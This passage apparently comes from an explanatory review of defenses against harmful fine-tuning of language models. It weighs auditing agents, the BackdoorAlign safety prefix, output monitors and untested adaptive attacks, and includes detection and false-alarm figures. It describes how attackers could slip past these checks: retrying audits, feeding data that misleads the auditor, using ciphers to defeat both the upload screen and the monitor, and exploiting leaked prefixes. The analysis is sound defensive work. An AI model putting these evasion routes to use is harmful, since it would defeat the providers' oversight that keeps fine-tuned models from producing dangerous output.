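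These rates are less precise than they look because each row includes only 100 audits of harmless jobs, so a 1% false-alarm rate means one false alarm. With all the tools, allowing that one false alarm raised detection from 6.2% to 56.2%. Adding the summaries lowered detection at a 1% false-alarm rate from 47.7% to 4.2%, and adding code raised it again, which suggests that a few high scores for harmless jobs had a large effect. Some of those scores were partly justified, since harmless fine-tuning can weaken refusals, and a provider would want to know about that.

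Even a 1% false-alarm rate would make a lot of work for a large service. If 100 of 100,000 jobs were attacks, the agent would flag about 56 attacks and 999 benign jobs, so only about one flagged job in nineteen would be an attack. People would have to review the flagged jobs before the provider rejected anyone.

The cheapest audits cost about $1 each, while the fine-tuning jobs in the study cost $120 on average. In these audits, an agent only reads the data and questions the two models, and it found 20.3% of attacks with a 1% false alarm rate. When another agent received the reports from ten such audits and investigated further, it found 49.4% of attacks with no false alarms. This would cost more than ten times as much as a single audit, but still much less than the training.

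Determined attackers could get around the audit as well. Egler and colleagues expect attackers to try data that the agent can't interpret or that misleads it, although the researchers' own attempts to distract the agent failed. Attackers can also try more than once. If each audit independently caught 56.2% of attacks, at least one of three attempts would get through 82% of the time. A provider could reduce that chance by investigating the whole account after a flag.

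Nobody in these studies tested an auditing agent on a model protected by BackdoorAlign. The two methods should complement each other, because the agent looks for the kind of cue that could compete with the prefix. If the provider's software added the prefix to the agent's questions, the agent wouldn't need to see it, and the prefix would stay out of its reports.

### Monitoring the answers

The provider can also use a separate model to check answers for harmful content while the fine-tuned model is in use. The customer can't fine-tune this monitor, and it doesn't depend on the prefix, so it could still work after BackdoorAlign failed. Egler and colleagues suggest that such monitoring may improve on their results, but leave it to future work.

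An attacker usually wants more than one answer, and each answer gives the monitor another chance to catch the attack. Suppose the monitor has only a 30% chance of catching each harmful answer, independent of the others. The chance that it misses ten in a row is 0.7¹⁰, or about 3%. If the provider suspends a model at the first confirmed case, even a mediocre monitor limits how many harmful answers an attacker can get from that model.

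In practice the successes wouldn't be independent, because a monitor that can't decode a cipher will miss every answer written in it. The monitor also needs extra computation for every answer, which weakens the case for BackdoorAlign as a low-overhead defense, and access to customers' conversations, which some businesses won't accept. Companies in medicine or security would trigger the monitor more often than others because their legitimate questions mention dangerous things.

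### Adaptive tests that are still missing

The conflicting trigger is the only adaptive fine-tuning attack on BackdoorAlign that Li and Kim describe. They tried it on Llama-2-7B-Chat, with two fixed settings and no response from the provider. A real attacker could train a model, test it, change the data and try again. The 18.76% and 26.79% are therefore better read as the results of a first attempt than as an upper limit on what an attacker could achieve.

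The effect of a leaked prefix on a later fine-tuning job is also unknown, whether the provider reuses the prefix or replaces it. A useful experiment would give the attacker the old prefix and compare the two policies. It could also reveal only part of the prefix, since a partial leak may be enough to weaken the link between the prefix and safe responses.

A third gap is the combined defense that a provider would probably run, with upload screening, a fresh prefix, an audit and a monitor. The published detection rates can't be multiplied to estimate how often an attack would get past all four, because the same trick might defeat several of them. A cipher, for example, could defeat both the upload screen and the monitor. Measuring the combination would require attackers who know about every layer and have time to adapt.
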